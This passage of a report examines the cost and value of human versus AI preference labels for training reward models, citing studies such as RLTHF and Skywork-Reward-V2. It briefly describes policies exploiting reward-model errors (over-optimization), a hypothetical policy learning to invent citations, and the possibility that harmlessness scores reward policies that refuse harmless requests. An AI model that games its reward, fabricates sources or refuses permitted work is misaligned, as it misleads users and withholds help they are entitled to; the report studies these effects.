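If annotators' errors are random, a reward model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. A model that always picked the better response would match a single annotator 84% of the time, because only the annotator's errors would cause a mismatch. On summaries, the reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels matched human choices 79.3% of the time, which is above the agreement rate between annotators.

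More labels cannot remove disagreement that comes from taste. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, extra labels measure that split more precisely, but no single answer will please everyone. Mistakes that annotators share are a worse problem. The Anthropic crowdworkers, for example, preferred responses with broken web addresses, and more labels from them would only strengthen that preference in the reward model.

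Developers can keep only the judgements on which annotators agree, but then they pay for feedback they do not use. Wang and colleagues applied several filters to criteria from annotators' comments, and only about 8% of the criteria passed them all. The requirement that annotators agree was by far the strictest filter. Some disagreement remains even in simple tasks. The three volunteers who checked those criteria against the comments agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

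### What another label buys

To study the value of extra labels, researchers choose one score, the gold reward, to stand in for true preferences. They train a reward model on comparisons, then select responses that it scores highly or train a model to produce them. As they optimize further, the gold reward rises and then falls, because more of the responses score highly only due to the reward model's errors. This decline is called over-optimization. The peak gold reward shows how much the reward model can improve responses.

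*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fixed the data at 90,000 comparisons and varied the size of the reward model. The gold-reward curves changed so smoothly with size that the researchers could predict the peak for each reward model. The peak therefore depends on more than the number of labels, and a developer can also invest in a larger reward model. NVIDIA's training was more stable with a larger reward model, which also suggests that size matters.

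*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the data instead, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To optimize against each reward model, the researchers sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt and kept the one it scored highest. With $M$ comparisons, the peak gain in gold reward closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. According to this formula, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200. At \$1 per label, the larger step costs \$150,000 and the smaller one \$600. A single extra label is worth about 700 times less at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

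The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits the results almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 versus 0.992). Under a plain logarithm, each doubling of the number of labels adds the same gain, so the gain per label still falls steeply. A straight line, under which every label adds the same gain, fits badly ($R^2$ of 0.571).

Better labels can improve a reward model when more labels of the same kind do not. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of them judged by models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model. After people and models checked and filtered the data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outscore, on average across six benchmarks, the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion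 parameters.

### Cheap AI labels and the errors they carry

The best argument for AI labels is that policies trained on them can be as good as those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues trained two policies for each of three tasks, one using a reward model trained on human labels and the other using a reward model trained on labels from PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. People judged the final responses. The table compares the results, in percent.

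| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64 | 63 |
| Harmless replies (starting model: 64) | 76 | 88 |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1 | 69.7 |

In direct comparisons, people liked the policies trained with human labels and with AI labels about equally on summaries and helpfulness. AI labels produced less accurate reward models but policies that were just as good, or better. One reason may be that the accuracy test used human labels from the same datasets, which favoured reward models trained on those labels. A reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produced. When Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the AI labeller,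 the prompt that produced the less accurate reward model led to the better policy.

The low price of model labels also makes it practical to relabel as the policy changes. Labelling five new sets of 50,000 pairs would cost \$250,000 with people at \$1 a pair and at most \$2,500 with a model at a cent a pair. Lee and colleagues had a small version of PaLM 2 score every rollout directly, which removes the need for a reward model that can go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small model labelled pairs to train a reward model. Direct scoring loses part of the saving from a reusable reward model because it needs a call to the judge for every rollout.

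The objection to AI labels is that a reward model learns the judge's systematic errors, and buying more labels does not remove them. Lambert describes AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Suppose people choose the better of two answers 84% of the time and make their mistakes at random. An AI judge chooses correctly 90% of the time, but it always prefers answers with invented citations, which appear in one pair in ten. With enough human labels, the random mistakes cancel out and the reward model learns to penalize invented citations. A reward model trained on the AI labels learns to favor them, however many labels the developer buys. A policy trained with that reward model will learn to invent citations, even though the AI judge was more accurate overall.

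How often AI labels are wrong depends on the judge and the task. Labels from the largest PaLM 2 matched people's choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the annotators felt confident. Its best results were 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. The smallest version matched people's choices on 62.7% of summary pairs, and in 56% of cases it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Current models are much better judges, so new AI labels probably contain fewer errors than these figures suggest.

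*HRLAIF* found that basic AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. This matters less in a training loop that already has a verifier, because the verifier can check the solutions to such problems while the AI judge labels the open questions.

Adding AI labels to human ones does not always improve a model. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds for the summary task, and the policy did no better than with human labels alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer work with formal guarantees for recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones. In practice, a developer has to choose carefully which items people judge if the mixture is to help.

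### Spending fewer human labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) send people the pairs that a model has probably labelled wrongly. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice well above the alternative, the program keeps the label because it fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices. The program reverses a label without human review if GPT-4o's choice scores far below the alternative, since the label then contradicts that pattern. People judge the pairs between these extremes, starting with those where the reward model's scores least support the label.

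The next round of training uses several copies of each human label, so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. The program repeats the cycle on a quarter of the data, and the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. People judge only 6% or 7% of all the pairs.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. With human judgements on 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and with 7% of the TL;DR pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Without any human labels, five rounds of the same procedure on HH-RLHF barely improved accuracy.

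They then trained policies on the relabelled data with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People | 55.7 | 60.2 |

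Human labels for 100,000 pairs cost \$100,000 at \$1 each. Having people label only a targeted 6% of the pairs costs \$6,000, plus up to \$1,000 for AI labels. This saves 93%, not counting the cost of retraining the reward model several times. The targeted labels also did better than a full set of human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to leaving noisy and biased labels out of the reward model's training data.

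The saving may be smaller in practice. The human corrections came from labels already in the datasets, and those labels seem to have been unusually consistent. The final reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF, whereas Lee and colleagues, using human labels, reached only 76.0% on its helpfulness comparisons and 72.1% on its harmlessness comparisons. This method sends the difficult pairs to people, and a single correction is less reliable if annotators often disagree about those pairs.

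#### People as guides for AI labellers

Liu and colleagues used human labels mainly to direct AI labelling. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about 1 million of the 40 million pairs, so they checked at most 2.5% of the total. The team tested each new reward model against the human labels and gave those labels as examples to the language models that labelled the rest. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human labels to help filter the remaining data.

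The method concentrates on pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. If $p$ is the probability the current reward model assigns to a person's choice, the program looks up $8(1-p)$ similar unchecked pairs, rounded up, and sends them to the language models. It looks up one pair when $p$ is 0.9 and four when it is 0.6. When the reward model gets the choice wrong, the program looks up eight.

Liu and colleagues measured how much people contributed in one round of this process. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had labelled added another 0.9 points.

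The way annotators worked greatly affected how much their labels improved the model. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain is too small to be meaningful, because the sets of pairs used in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. The score reached 72.1 when annotators had guidelines that a language model had written for each pair. It reached 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants, and had to check facts and test code. These labels take longer to make and cost more, but eight times the improvement could easily justify a higher price.

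These results suggest that a human label is most valuable when a careful person with good tools labels a pair that the AI judge is likely to get wrong, and the developer also uses the label to test or instruct that judge. Another quick verdict on an easy pair adds the least value. Lee and colleagues also argue that trained human experts should remain the standard for judging AI labels in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

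### Harmlessness gained per label

Few studies measure how much each additional label improves harmlessness. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the more harmless response in 82.8% of the relevant tests in RMB, a reward-model benchmark, but they don't report how that figure changed as they added human labels. Xu and colleagues' HH-RLHF results combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score.

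The experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the cost per point of improvement. Their harmlessness data had just over 40,000 training pairs. Human labels raised the share of harmless replies by 12 percentage points, and AI labels by 24. At the label prices they calculated for summaries, 40,000 human labels would cost \$26,800, or about \$2,200 per point, and the same number of AI labels would cost \$2,400, or \$100 per point. These are averages over the whole dataset, so they do not show how much another thousand labels would add.

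These scores also don't account for over-refusal. The evaluators marked each reply as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. Some of the AI labels' advantage could come from the policy refusing more often.

Results from Mu and colleagues at OpenAI show how much it matters how labels are used. Their rule-based rewards relied on 518 human labels, while a comparison model was trained on about 26,800 human safety ratings. With about 2% as many labels, the model trained with rules achieved most of the comparison model's safety and refused far fewer harmless requests. To find out how much more labels would help, a developer would have to train on several different numbers of safety labels and measure harmful replies and needless refusals each time.
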